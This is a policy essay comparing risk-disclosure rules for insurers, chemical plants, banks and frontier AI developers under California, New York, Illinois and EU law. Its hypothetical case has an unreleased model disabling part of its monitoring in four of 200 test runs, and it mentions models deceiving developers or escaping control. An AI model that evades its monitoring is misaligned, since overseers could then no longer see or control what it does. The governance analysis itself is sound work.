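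From 2028, the New York office must also write an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders. Besides anonymised information about incidents, the report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, provided it does not compromise trade secrets or security. The office could therefore describe in general terms what it learns about internal models.

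The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers and so already handles confidential information from regulated firms. Several of the ten legislative findings that open the bill praise transparency, but none explains why the summaries should be confidential. The exemption cites the wrong section for the duty to send the summaries, probably because the drafters adapted it from California's law, where that duty appears alongside the publication rules.

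Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) adds that the office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Outsiders can then at least see which of the companies required to send summaries to the state have registered with it.

Illinois requires similar public documents under SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a published framework and a transparency report that summarises the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments. The framework must address risks from internal use, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the summaries must be machine-readable, so that developers' claims about their models are easier to verify. This format should also make companies easier to compare, provided they report comparable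 information.

Illinois also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and it sets rules for publishing the results. California and New York do not require these audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Sources differ on when the rest of the Illinois law takes effect. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives 1 January 2027, but the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

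### What developers publish by choice

In a letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. OpenAI's published policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. For released models, California now requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their assessments, but they can still choose how much more to disclose.

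AI developers have more choice about what to publish on models they use only internally. Anthropic discussed its unreleased model in the August 2026 Risk Report, although California's SB 53 would have allowed it to describe the risks of using that model in a confidential summary alone. Anthropic still redacts some passages from the public version. Under the law, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also choose whether to publish what they know about their own internal models.

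SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the law. If a large developer promised in its framework to publish regular reports on internal models and then stopped, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer could avoid the penalty by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Anthropic's promise of Risk Reports probably isn't enforceable this way, because it is in the company's voluntary policy, not its legal-compliance documents.

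Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers voluntary reports as well as documents that the law requires. A developer that publishes more about its internal models therefore gives the Attorney General more statements to challenge than a competitor that says nothing.

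Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, competition could push developers to disclose less. That pressure remains for internal models, because California sets no minimum for what developers must disclose publicly about any particular one.

### A model before and after release

Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January and gives it only to its own engineers. In 200 runs of a test designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model disables part of its monitoring four times. The company doubts that the model could cause a catastrophe but is not certain, so it adds a second monitoring system. In October it releases the model in the United States and the EU. For simplicity, suppose New York's law is already in force.

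By about April, California's office should have a summary of the company's assessment. SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be, so this one might describe the four failures or mention only "some attempts to evade monitoring". New York's office should receive a summary too and could share it with other authorities. The company would not yet have to send the AI Office a Model Report. The public would have only the company's framework, which explains its general approach to assessing such risks.

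The company would not have to file an incident report in California. The state's definition of an incident covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Similar deception during ordinary work could count as an incident if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In October the AI Office would receive the Model Report with the test results. Five runs chosen at random from the 200 would have about a 10% chance of including any of the four failures. But the developer must also send records that materially help the office understand a systemic risk, and the records of these four failures probably would. The EU public might receive a high-level summary.

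California's public would receive a transparency report, but it is debatable whether the report would have to mention the January test. It must summarise the developer's risk assessments of the model under its framework. The framework covers internal use, so on a literal reading the report must include the January assessment. The developer could reply that the Legislature deliberately took internal-use assessments out of the public documents, and that the report needs to summarise only the assessment made for the release. If the company had never released the model, no transparency report would be due.

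### Where each system draws the line

Insurers describe the same business in different documents for different readers. The EU Code similarly provides for a Model Report and a public summary of it, but the summary is conditional, whereas insurers' public report, the SFCR, is compulsory.

Whether California has a risk report published or sent to regulators depends mainly on whether the developer has deployed the model. This makes some sense because customers and other companies rely on a released model and need to know its weaknesses. But a model can have the same weaknesses before its release, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which could harm people outside the company who have never used it.

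The table shows who receives what, leaving aside incident reports and audits. It omits Illinois, whose public documents are similar to California's.

| Reader | European insurers from 2027 | California | New York from 2027 | EU Code signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | SFCR in two parts; selected templates | Framework; transparency report for each deployed model | Framework; transparency report for each deployed model | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary for systemic risk |
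| The regulator, in confidence | ORSA report; RSR; remaining templates | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Summaries of internal-use assessments, which the office may share with other authorities | Full framework and Model Reports |
| The regulator, if it asks | Other regular material prepared for the board | SB 53 sets no routine procedure for requesting more | The amended act's reporting rules set no routine procedure for requesting more | Model architecture; detailed evaluation records; key risk decisions |

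## Whom a public risk report is for: policyholders and people affected by AI

Insurers under Solvency II and large AI developers in California must both publish reports, but only the insurance rules specify whom the reports are for. A report's addressees are the people to whom the firm owes the disclosure. Policyholders are addressees of an insurer's report even if few of them read it. Journalists and competitors may also find the report useful, but the insurer has not failed in its duty if it leaves out something that only they wanted to know.

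Whom a report is for also affects what belongs in it. When the SFCR was still a single document, it was unclear whom it was for, and EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) lists the complaints. One respondent wanted to stop treating the supervisor as a possible reader, because supervisors' interest in governance had shaped a document that other people might not care about. Another thought the report went far beyond what policyholders needed. A third doubted that any one report could satisfy both ordinary customers and analysts. EIOPA proposed separate parts for these two groups, and wanted the policyholder part only from insurers with external policyholders.

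### Why insurers owe policyholders a report

A policyholder has paid for a contractual promise, so she has much the same reason to ask about her insurer's finances as a lender has to ask about a borrower's.

A policyholder also bears the loss if her insurer fails. The pensioner in the earlier example is due €10,000 a year. If her insurer fails and can pay only 70% of what it owes, she loses €3,000 a year.

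A driver who dislikes what an insurer's report says can switch at the next renewal, which gives the insurer a reason to stay sound. A pensioner who has exchanged her savings for a lifetime pension usually can't move it. Solvency II requires the insurer to publish for her too, so the ability to leave cannot be the whole reason for the duty.

Lastly, she has protections besides the report. The supervisor can intervene while the insurer still has money, and some European countries have guarantee schemes that pay part of what a failed insurer owes. If a scheme topped up her pension to 90% of its full amount, she would lose €1,000 a year instead of €3,000. The EU has no common scheme, so this protection varies by country. Where the protection is good, it matters less whether she understood the report.

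### Accident victims and captive insurers

An insurer's failure can also hurt people who never bought anything from it. Suppose a haulage group owns a captive insurer, and one of the group's lorries hits a cyclist. If the haulage company cannot pay the compensation, the cyclist may depend on the captive to pay it.

Article 51(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) lets captives skip the policyholder part of the SFCR if they meet two conditions. A captive must cover only companies in the group and people eligible under the group's policies, and those people must account for less than 5% of the money it sets aside for claims. It also must not provide any compulsory third-party liability insurance. Article 51(4) imposes these and other conditions on captives that provide reinsurance. If the haulage captive provides the group's compulsory motor cover, it must therefore publish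 the policyholder part even though its only customers are its sister companies.

The directive does not explain this exception. Its recital on captives mentions only their "particular risk profile". Even if the aim is to protect accident victims, the report seems unlikely to help the cyclist directly, since people do not check the accounts of a lorry's insurer before an accident. Any benefit would have to come through someone else, such as a journalist or a victims' group that noticed the captive was financially weak and complained publicly.

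The same exception appears in the rules on supervision. A captive with compulsory liability business loses the relief that lets captives carry out their ORSA every two years, unless it also qualifies as a small and non-complex insurer. It also loses captives' automatic exemption from item-by-item reporting during the year. The European Union therefore removes reliefs from both public and confidential reporting where outsiders could be hurt.

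### People who did not choose an AI developer

A frontier developer's customers have contracts with it, but many of the people its models could harm do not. California's SB 53 includes harm to these people in its definition of catastrophic risk but excludes a fall in the value of shares, such as an investor's losses on the developer's stock. The transparency report required by the law is not addressed to anyone in particular. It must give any "natural person", not just customers, a way to contact the developer, although the law does not require the developer to reply.

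These people could also lose more than a policyholder could. A policyholder's claim is limited to what the insurer promised to pay, whereas someone infected with a pathogen that a model helped to design could die.

People affected by AI also cannot escape the risk by leaving a developer. Someone who cancels her subscription because she distrusts a developer can still be harmed by a cyberattack that another customer carries out with its model. If enough people cancelled, the developer would lose revenue and might become more careful. By contrast, a driver who leaves a weak insurer is safer at once, even if nobody else leaves.

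SB 53 creates no guarantee fund for victims and does not require developers to carry liability insurance. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law. An injured person would have to seek compensation under other laws, and would probably have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which may be difficult after an anonymous attack.

People exposed to AI risks are therefore more like the cyclist than the pensioner, except that no compulsory insurance gives them someone to claim from.

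### The right to know about chemical plants

US law on industrial hazards is a closer parallel. People who live near a chemical plant usually have no contract with it, but they would suffer if it leaked and could escape the risk only by moving. Legislators gave them a right to information despite the lack of a contract.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (U.S. Code, 2017) requires plants to report hazardous chemicals to a local emergency planning committee, a state commission and the fire department. Anyone may ask the committee for the safety data sheets. *EPCRA Section 324* (2022), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, adds that emergency plans and forms reporting toxic releases must also be available to the public, subject to rules on trade secrets. The purpose of the reporting, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazardous Chemical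 Reporting* rules, is to give the public important information about the hazardous chemicals in their communities.

A separate programme under the Clean Air Act is more like AI risk reporting, because it requires firms to analyse the disasters they might cause. Plants must write risk management plans that describe worst-case accidents and how far the effects could reach. Congress at first required public access to the whole plan, but in 1999 it restricted access to the worst-case sections out of concern that posting a large database of them online would create law-enforcement and national security risks (EPA, 2013). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Access* rules, anyone can still read paper copies of those sections in reading rooms, and people who live or work nearby can read more of them than other people can.

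The table combines the two programmes:

| Information | Who can get it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an address may be in a plant's danger zone | Anyone | None |
| Names, approximate amounts and storage of a plant's chemicals | Anyone | Written request about a specific plant; for amounts under 10,000 pounds that the authorities have no data on, a general reason too |
| Where a chemical is on the site | Fire department, local committee and state commission; the public too, unless the plant objects | On request |
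| Worst-case scenarios for plants in or within reach of the reader's local planning district | People who live or work in the district | Proof of home or workplace, and a signature; no copying |
| Worst-case scenarios for other plants | Anyone | Photo identification and a signature; ten plants a month; no copying |

People have more access to information if they are more exposed to the risk or have a job to do in an emergency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a plant may ask to withhold a chemical's location from the public but may not withhold it from the fire department, whose crews might otherwise walk into the chemical unknowingly. The fire department can also inspect the site.

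These rights are not always easy to use. The EPA (2026) admits that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. It has repeatedly changed the rules on who may ask a plant directly for information about its hazards. In 2017 it gave this right to any member of the public, and in 2019 it abolished the right. In 2024 it restored the right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, a distance that covers 90% of the worst-case toxic releases. In February 2026 it proposed replacing the right with a government website that people could search by county or plant name, with no map.

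According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the 2024 version is due to apply from 10 May 2027 unless the agency rescinds it first. Meanwhile, the existing website is offline, as EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* confirmed in July 2026.

Commenters on the proposal disagree about whether the public should have this information. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) replies that restrictions put first responders, workers and neighbouring communities at unnecessary risk.

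The evidence does not settle whether publishing worst-case scenarios does more good than harm. The EPA knows of no new data linking publication to crime. It cites researchers who found 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites, with no terrorist event in North America's process industries after the 1970s. But the scenarios have been hard to obtain since 1999, so we can infer little from this record about what attackers would have done with them. In 2000, the agency predicted that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe. It also cites a 2025 review, still a preprint, which found that people who learn about an emergency in advance know more and are more inclined to act, which is a reason to inform those who can act on the information.

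### Publish for them, or act for them?

People who cannot opt out of a risk arguably have a stronger claim to a public report than customers do. A large customer can refuse to sign until the developer answers its questions. A bystander has no such leverage, and she can only object, vote or prepare for an emergency if she knows about the danger. She also cannot tell whether a regulator is too lenient with a developer unless she can see some of what the regulator saw.

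The opposite conclusion is that a regulator should read the report on her behalf. Someone who lives near a plant can learn what the siren means and which road to take, but someone who reads that a model might help to make a pathogen can do very little to protect herself. A regulator with the right powers could protect everyone at once. Publication might even increase her risk if the report contained details that an attacker could use.

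This second argument depends on the regulator being able and willing to act. Insurance supervisors can demand more capital and, as a last resort, withdraw a licence. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but not their summaries about internal models. It also gives the office no power to stop a developer from using or releasing a model, so a resident could reasonably doubt that the office would protect her.

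The first argument supports publishing what bystanders could use, such as the kinds of harm a developer thinks possible, how serious it believes they are and what it has done about them. It does not support publishing every test result. The chemical rules give the public an outline and the fire department the details, which suggests that legislators need not choose a single conclusion.

### A hospital, a town and a rival

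Suppose a hospital uses developer A's model to summarise patient records. The hospital is much like a policyholder, because it has a contract, would suffer if the model failed, and could switch suppliers with some trouble. It could learn the model's intended uses and any general restrictions from A's transparency report. The rest of the report would be less helpful because it concerns catastrophic risk, and getting one patient's dose wrong falls far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. To find out how reliable the model is in everyday use, the hospital would have to run its own tests or ask A before signing.

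The same hospital has no contract with developer B, but B's model might escape control and shut down the hospital's computers. Ending its contract with A would not reduce that risk, and it has none with B to end. The hospital therefore has a claim to information from both developers. As A's customer, it wants to know whether A's model works, and as a bystander, it wants a warning about the danger from B's model.

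A hospital might have to treat the victims of an attack, which gives it a claim to more detail than the general public receives, as the fire department has under the chemical rules. SB 53 does not provide for this, because hospitals and local emergency services are not among the bodies with which the state may share incident reports.

If AI law copied the six-mile rule, residents of a town with no data centre nearby would have no right to information from any developer. But a pathogen could reach them, or a cyberattack could cut off their water, wherever the model was running. Distance is a good guide to who would breathe in a chlorine leak, but it is almost useless for identifying who these AI risks would affect.

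Chemical plants also put many people at risk. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, estimates that over 177 million Americans live in the worst-case zone of at least one plant. But each of them has a special claim only to the scenarios for the plants whose zones they live in. With AI, nearly everyone has the same claim on every frontier developer, so proof of address could not separate the people at risk from the rest. A report available to everyone affected would therefore also be available to attackers.

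Access could still depend on a reader's role. The town's water company might receive a confidential warning about the kind of attack to prepare for, while residents received a plain account of the danger. This would work only if the organisations responsible for relaying the information passed it on. In a 2023 survey that the EPA cites, 2,554 local emergency planning committees were active and about 1,236 were inactive or of unknown status. Up to a third of committees, then, might not have answered a resident who asked about a nearby plant.

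A rival developer, C, would probably read A's report more closely than the hospital or anyone in the town. C might copy a safeguard, which would be good for everyone. It might also learn how capable A's unreleased model is and hurry to catch up. Either way, the report is not written for C. If A removed a passage useful only to C, nobody with a claim on A would be worse off.

In insurance, it is a little less clear whether the public report is also for competitors. Respondents to EIOPA counted other insurance companies among the SFCR's professional readers, and one said that companies wanted to compare themselves with others. The part of the SFCR for "market professionals" does not obviously exclude them. In AI, there is also a safety reason to inform rivals. If A finds that one of its safeguards fails, C's model may have the same flaw, and the public would be safer if C knew. A would still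 owe this duty to the public, but could meet much of it by telling C privately.

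## Who reads public risk reports and what they do with them

Hardly any policyholders read the Solvency and Financial Condition Reports (SFCRs) that European insurers have published since 2017. But investors react to some of the figures, comparison websites and consumer groups pass the figures on, and insurers whose published solvency ratio falls tend to raise it the next year. Nearly all the evidence that the reports have an effect concerns the figures rather than the long descriptions around them. An AI developer's risk report is mostly description, so this evidence gives less reason to expect it to have similar effects.

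### Nine downloads a month

GDV's *Does the SFCR serve its purpose?* (2024), a leaflet from the German insurers' trade association, shows that average downloads per company fell from 33 a month for the 2017 reports to 9 a month for the 2022 reports. Large insurers averaged 13 a month, some companies had none, and no insurer reported any questions about the contents. GDV also calculates that there was one download for every 264,000 insurance policies, but doesn't state whether this is based on a month's downloads or a year's.

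The figures are good evidence that ordinary policyholders don't read SFCRs, because even if the true average were three times as high, it would be tiny compared with the number of customers. GDV does lobby for shorter reports, so low figures help its case, and the leaflet does not give the number of companies that supplied data. Some of the fall may be due to curiosity wearing off after the first reports.

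Download counts are poor evidence that nobody uses SFCRs, because one download can serve many people. Milliman's *Analysing 2025 Solvency and Financial Condition Reports (SFCRs) of life insurers* (2026) covers 652 companies. If a Milliman analyst downloads a German insurer's report once, the count rises by one, however many people read the analysis. *Solvency & Reinsurance in Europe*, by the large reinsurer SCOR, draws on public data from 2,500 companies. According to Hanika's *Market discipline in life insurance* (2025), Germany's largest comparison website, Check24, shows financial strength ratings beside its annuity offers, and those ratings are based on the published solvency ratios. A customer who picks an annuity there may be using a figure from an SFCR without knowing that SFCRs exist.

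Some insurers also make their reports hard to find. Better Finance, a European federation of investors and users of financial services, looked for the reports of the ten largest life insurers in each of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. It could not find some of them on Google, and finding them on the companies' websites was nearly impossible. An Italian industry representative told the researchers that most Italian insurers had begun sending reports only on request. That remark was about Italy, so it may not explain the German figures. Still, low readership is weak evidence of low interest when an insurer makes its report hard to find.

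### Long sentences and copied text

The comments EIOPA published in 2019 suggest why people might give up on an SFCR. One respondent said the reports averaged over 100 pages and cost millions of euros overall. Others objected to governance sections that seemed copied from company handbooks, passages that repeated the annual accounts, and figures that were hard to extract and compare automatically.

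Some of the respondents were insurers, who write these reports. EIOPA agreed that the prescribed structure caused duplication, but held insurers solely responsible for keeping the content specific to their business. It also criticised their habit of repeating the legal requirements, which professional readers should already understand.

Gatzert and Heidinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions*, measured the length and readability of the first SFCRs of 48 listed insurers. The median report had about 39,000 words and the longest had 171,000. Sentences averaged 35 words, against 27 in an earlier study of US companies' annual filings. The average is still about 33 without one insurer that averaged 136 because its long bulleted lists had no full stops. The SFCRs were generally shorter than the same companies' annual reports but harder to read.

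Sentence length is a crude measure that doesn't show what a reader understood. People respond to an insurer's risk when it is stated simply. Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2018), in *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 181 people what they would pay for insurance, with real money at stake. The amount dropped sharply as the chance of the insurer defaulting rose. Hanika and Gatzert (2024) ran two survey experiments, with 529 and 543 Germans, on how people choose a life insurer. Financial strength mattered more to them than service quality, sustainability or how they dealt with the company, and they were keenest to avoid below-average ratings. In these experiments the researchers had already reduced the risk to a number or a grade, whereas a policyholder with an SFCR has to find it in 39,000 words.

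### What share prices did

Gatzert and Heidinger also tested whether investors reacted to the first SFCRs. Their method, an event study, compares a share's return after publication with the return one would have expected anyway. For each insurer, they used the previous 250 trading days to estimate how its shares moved with the European stock market, then calculated:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

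Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%. The share should rise by 0.6%, so if it falls by 0.4%, its abnormal return is −1.0%. Gatzert and Heidinger added up these abnormal returns from the day of publication to the fifth trading day after it.

The average total was +0.27%, too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because good and bad news cancelled out. Sorting companies by their solvency ratio without certain adjustments and temporary reliefs that insurers may use showed a clearer pattern. This unadjusted ratio averaged 176%, compared with a reported 198%, and was mostly new information, because only one company in the sample, Munich Re, had stated it in its annual report. Shares in the fifth of insurers with the lowest unadjusted ratios lost a statistically significant 2.49% on average,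 while the fifth with the highest ratios did not gain significantly. Each group had only about ten companies, so a few share prices could account for much of this pattern.

When Gatzert and Heidinger compared several features of the reports at once, the key figures mattered more than the tone, length or readability of the text. Investors may still have used the text, because Gatzert and Heidinger measured tone by counting negative words, which would not pick out one important warning, such as the coastal insurer's dependence on two reinsurers.

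*The information content of the Solvency II ratio relative to earnings* (Mukhtarov, Schoute and Wielhouwer, 2022) examines 571 announcements by 46 European insurers between 2012 and 2018. Before Solvency II, investors reacted to surprises in earnings but not in the solvency ratio. Under Solvency II, they reacted to both, apparently because the new ratio depends on an insurer's risk rather than its volume of business.

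Later evidence is less consistent. In a German doctoral thesis, *Marktdisziplin im Finanzsektor*, Rohatsch (2024) tracked share prices around the SFCRs of 2017 to 2021, from 20 trading days before publication to 20 after. The reactions varied widely in strength and direction, and significant ones often came only three or four weeks after publication. Investors may need that long to work through the reports, or they may have been reacting to the other financial news that insurers publish in the spring. Rohatsch raises this second possibility about a similarly late reaction to confirmed credit ratings, and it seems to apply to the SFCRs too.

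Investors reacted more strongly to changes in ratings. When an agency downgraded an insurer's rating or its outlook, the shares lost nearly 5% on average by the third trading day after the announcement, although the sample included few downgrades. Rohatsch suggests that investors can judge a single symbol faster than a long report. But agencies can also use solvency disclosures to set their ratings, so part of the reaction to a downgrade may be a delayed reaction to an SFCR. Rohatsch concludes that there is at least weak market discipline.

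### Customers of weaker insurers

Hanika tested whether customers react to changes in insurers' solvency ratios, using data from 2016 to 2023 on 58 German life insurers with about 85% of the market's premiums. Among the half with lower ratios, a fall in the ratio went with slower growth in premiums the following year. The effect was small. On his main estimate, an insurer whose ratio dropped from 150% to 120% would take in about 0.5% less in premiums than it would have without the drop. He found no significant reaction among customers of the stronger half. He also found some sign that customers of weaker insurers cashed in their policies early after a fall, but this result depended on the statistical method.

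The insurers themselves seemed to react more strongly. Hanika's estimates imply that an insurer whose ratio fell from 200% to 180% would regain about 3 to 10 percentage points the next year because of the fall. He found little evidence that unusual rises led to falls, as they should have if the recoveries were due to chance. The pattern also held when he accounted for insurers close to the legal minimum, so pressure from supervisors is less likely to be the main cause.

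It doesn't rule that pressure out, because every insurer in the sample both published its ratio and reported it to the supervisor. The data therefore cannot show what would have happened if only the supervisor had received the ratio. Hanika also notes that German customers already reacted to rating changes before Solvency II, which raises the question of whether they needed compulsory disclosure. His answer is that ratings don't cover every insurer, involve possible conflicts of interest and mainly serve investors.

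His most striking figure, a 57.1% cut in an insurer's probability of default from public disclosure, comes from a model of an insurer whose customers react to its published ratio. No one has observed such a fall in real insolvencies. In the same model, stronger customer reactions could make default more likely in very competitive markets, where insurers earn little on each policy.

### Ratios, tables or text

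GDV wants the SFCR reformed again within three years of the new rules taking effect. It would replace the policyholder part with the solvency ratios and cut the professional part down to the data tables, which already contain more than 1,300 data points. The share-price studies give this proposal some support, since investors reacted mainly to figures. GDV's download counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they are for the old single report and don't measure how many policyholders would read a five-page policyholder part.

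Much would also depend on which ratio policyholders saw. Two life insurers in Hanika's sample had ratios that, without adjustments and reliefs, averaged 32% and 47% over eight years. They met the 100% minimum only because of temporary reliefs. A customer shown only the reported ratio would have had no reason to worry about either insurer. The tables show the difference, but customers are unlikely to look for it among 1,300 data points.

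Insurance Europe's *EIOPA consultation on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2025) sets out the European industry's view of the tables. The association supports central publication in principle, as long as EIOPA takes the figures from data that supervisors already receive and insurers keep control of their own published numbers. It opposes adding a public table on how adjusted interest rates affect insurers' liabilities by country and currency, because it thinks that much detail is better suited to supervisors.

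Better Finance uses both the figures and the text. It works with a German policyholders' association and a research firm to give life insurers green, yellow, red or grey lights on eight indicators. Grey marks a solvency ratio so high that customers may be losing out on benefits. One indicator is transparency, which BdV and Better Finance (2021) scored from −2 to 19 by checking whether an insurer explained the change in its solvency ratio, whether it dealt with climate risk and how convincing its pay policy was. The researchers found a lot of standardised text, but also a useful picture of each insurer's governance and attitude to risk.

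When the German association and the research firm began these comparisons in 2017, insurers objected that comparison was meaningless because each company's risk profile was unique. The researchers dismissed this objection because all SFCRs share a structure and a set of tables. The objection is also hard to reconcile with GDV's later proposal, since readers need more explanation, not less, if the same figure means different things at different companies.

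In March, Better Finance (2026) opposed EIOPA's plan to delete a guideline on how insurers group their assets in the SFCR. It argued that insurers too often report investment funds as a single class, although a fund can hold almost anything. Suppose an insurer reports €100 million in funds, and share prices fall by 39%, the drop that the standard formula assumes for shares listed in Europe and other OECD countries. If the funds hold only government bonds, the fall costs the insurer nothing directly. If they hold half their money in shares, the insurer loses €19.5 million. Better Finance wants insurers to publish what the funds contain. This would make the figures more useful without adding much text, so the dispute with the industry is partly about how much outsiders should see, regardless of format.

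### Who reads AI risk reports

Some readers of AI risk reports are easy to identify because they publish what they think. Zvi Mowshowitz passed on an argument from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, much as Check24 passes on a grade from an SFCR. METR's reviewers questioned the company about a section of the February report. Greg Casar, a legislator, wanted the logs behind the company's assurances, which suggests that a summary would not have satisfied him. Rival developers probably read these documents closely too, but they have little reason to say so.

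These examples all concern Anthropic, so they don't show that other developers' system cards attract the same attention. They also show only that people found things to criticise, not that the company became safer as a result. In insurance, researchers could at least look for a change in premiums or in the following year's solvency ratio.

An event study of share prices would be a poor way to gauge the danger disclosed in an AI developer's risk report, even if the developer's shares were listed. Investors and policyholders both lose if an insurer fails, so a fall in its share price is a rough sign of danger to customers too. But an AI developer's investors might welcome news that worries everyone else. For example, the company's value could rise if a report revealed an unreleased model far ahead of its competitors.

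GDV's solution would be hard to apply to AI developers too, because they have no solvency ratio to publish. Investors largely ignored the old solvency ratio, and readers might do the same with a bare table of test scores. Because the report listed its core threats, Mowshowitz could object that cyberattacks were not among them. A table of scores might not have shown him which threats the company considered central.

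### How many readers are enough

A small number of readers can still find a mistake. If each download represents a different person with an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular error, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of 108 readers a year will notice it. With 396 readers, the equivalent of GDV's earlier 33 downloads a month, the chance is about 98%. The fall in downloads would therefore matter, but the report would still be worth publishing. The calculation is too optimistic if readers behave alike. If they all read only the solvency ratio, they will miss an error in the governance chapter, however many of them there are.

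Too few policyholders read SFCRs to discipline insurers directly. Publication can still be justified, because analysts and comparison websites can read the reports for them. But low readership is a reason to shorten the narrative, especially text that insurers copy from handbooks or repeat every year. Insurers could cut that text with almost no loss, provided they kept the explanations readers need to interpret the figures.

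AI developers have less to cut, but they could still make their reports easier to use. A developer could present its test results in the same table each time, with the previous model's scores alongside, and use the text only to explain why it chose those tests, what result would have changed its decision, and why it accepts the remaining risk.

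## The argument that confidentiality makes firms more candid

A firm may admit less in a risk report if customers, journalists and rivals will read it. Bank regulators in the United States defend confidentiality by arguing that a firm will tell its supervisor more in private, and that the supervisor can do more with the information than the public can.

### What candour is

Candour is the willingness to write down what one believes about one's own risks, even when it is unwelcome. The managers of the coastal insurer in the earlier example guess that if one reinsurer failed, the other would have a 60% chance of failing too. If they put this guess in their ORSA report, the report is candid even if it is inaccurate because the true chance is 90%. It can still be candid but incomplete if they have overlooked a material risk, such as a weakness in the computer system that pays claims. If the managers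 believed 60% but wrote 10%, they would lack candour even if 10% proved to be right.

A report can also comply with the rules without being candid. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, drafted a model law on the ORSA for states to adopt. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) requires the chief risk officer or a similar executive to sign the summary report. By signing, the executive confirms that, as far as they know, the insurer follows the process described in the report and the board or one of its committees has a copy. The executive does not have to confirm that the report includes the managers' real worries. The act's section on sanctions penalises only late filing, though other laws may punish lying to a regulator.

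Confidentiality can at best improve candour. It does nothing to correct an honest mistake, which may survive longer if fewer people see it.

### Why a firm might say less in public

The argument has four steps:

1. Admitting a serious risk is costly, because the regulator may demand changes.
2. Publication adds to the cost, because customers may leave and competitors may learn something useful.
3. Firms admit less when admissions cost more.
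4. The regulator needs the admission more than the public does, because it can act on it.

If all four are true, publication deprives the regulator of information and gives the public a blander document than the regulator would have received in private.

Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) that publication makes it more expensive for supervisors to collect information. US examiners rate banks from one (best) to five on measures such as capital and asset quality, relying partly on what the banks tell them. A bank that reveals a problem has to deal with the supervisor and, if the supervisor publishes the results, with the market too. This hardly matters to a healthy bank but could matter a great deal to a weak one, so publication would discourage candor in the banks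 that the supervisor most needs to hear from. The supervisor would then have to accept worse information or spend more to get it. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) gives a shorter version of the argument.

Prescott and Slivinski compare the supervisor to a police officer who protects a source to keep the information coming. The comparison is a little generous to banks, because a police source usually informs on someone else, while a bank reports on itself and so has a reason to hold back even in private.

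Prescott and Slivinski do not oppose all publication. They supported publishing the results of a test that US authorities had just run to see whether the 19 largest banks could survive a severe recession, because the aim was to restore confidence. But they don't explain why a weak bank would be more honest in that test than in a routine examination.

The argument is about reports that supervisors write using information from banks. Insurers and AI developers write their own risk reports, so they also control the wording. If publication makes banks less forthcoming, it could well affect these firms at least as much.

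### The reasons that banking and insurance law give

Candour is the main reason for the bank examination privilege, a rule that US federal courts developed to limit the use of examination records in private lawsuits. According to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, every federal circuit recognises the privilege. It protects examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations unless the other side shows good cause to see them. A court ruling quoted in *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016) extends the privilege to banks' responses.

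In a leading 1992 case, shareholders suing a bank's holding company had subpoenaed examination reports. In a passage that the law firm K&L Gates quotes, Judge Ginsburg described bank supervision as "relatively informal and more or less continuous" and reasoned that communication between a bank and its supervisors must be the same. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* traces the secrecy of bank examinations to an older concern, the fear that rumours would start a run.

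Regulators still rely on this argument. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stated in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that protecting its confidential information is "necessary for the candid information exchange" behind effective supervision. In the same bulletin, it announced a proposal to relax the rules. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that a bank could show such information to up to two potential merger partners without asking the OCC first, and that the public could request it after 25 years. The OCC evidently thinks banks can remain candid even if some of this information is disclosed.

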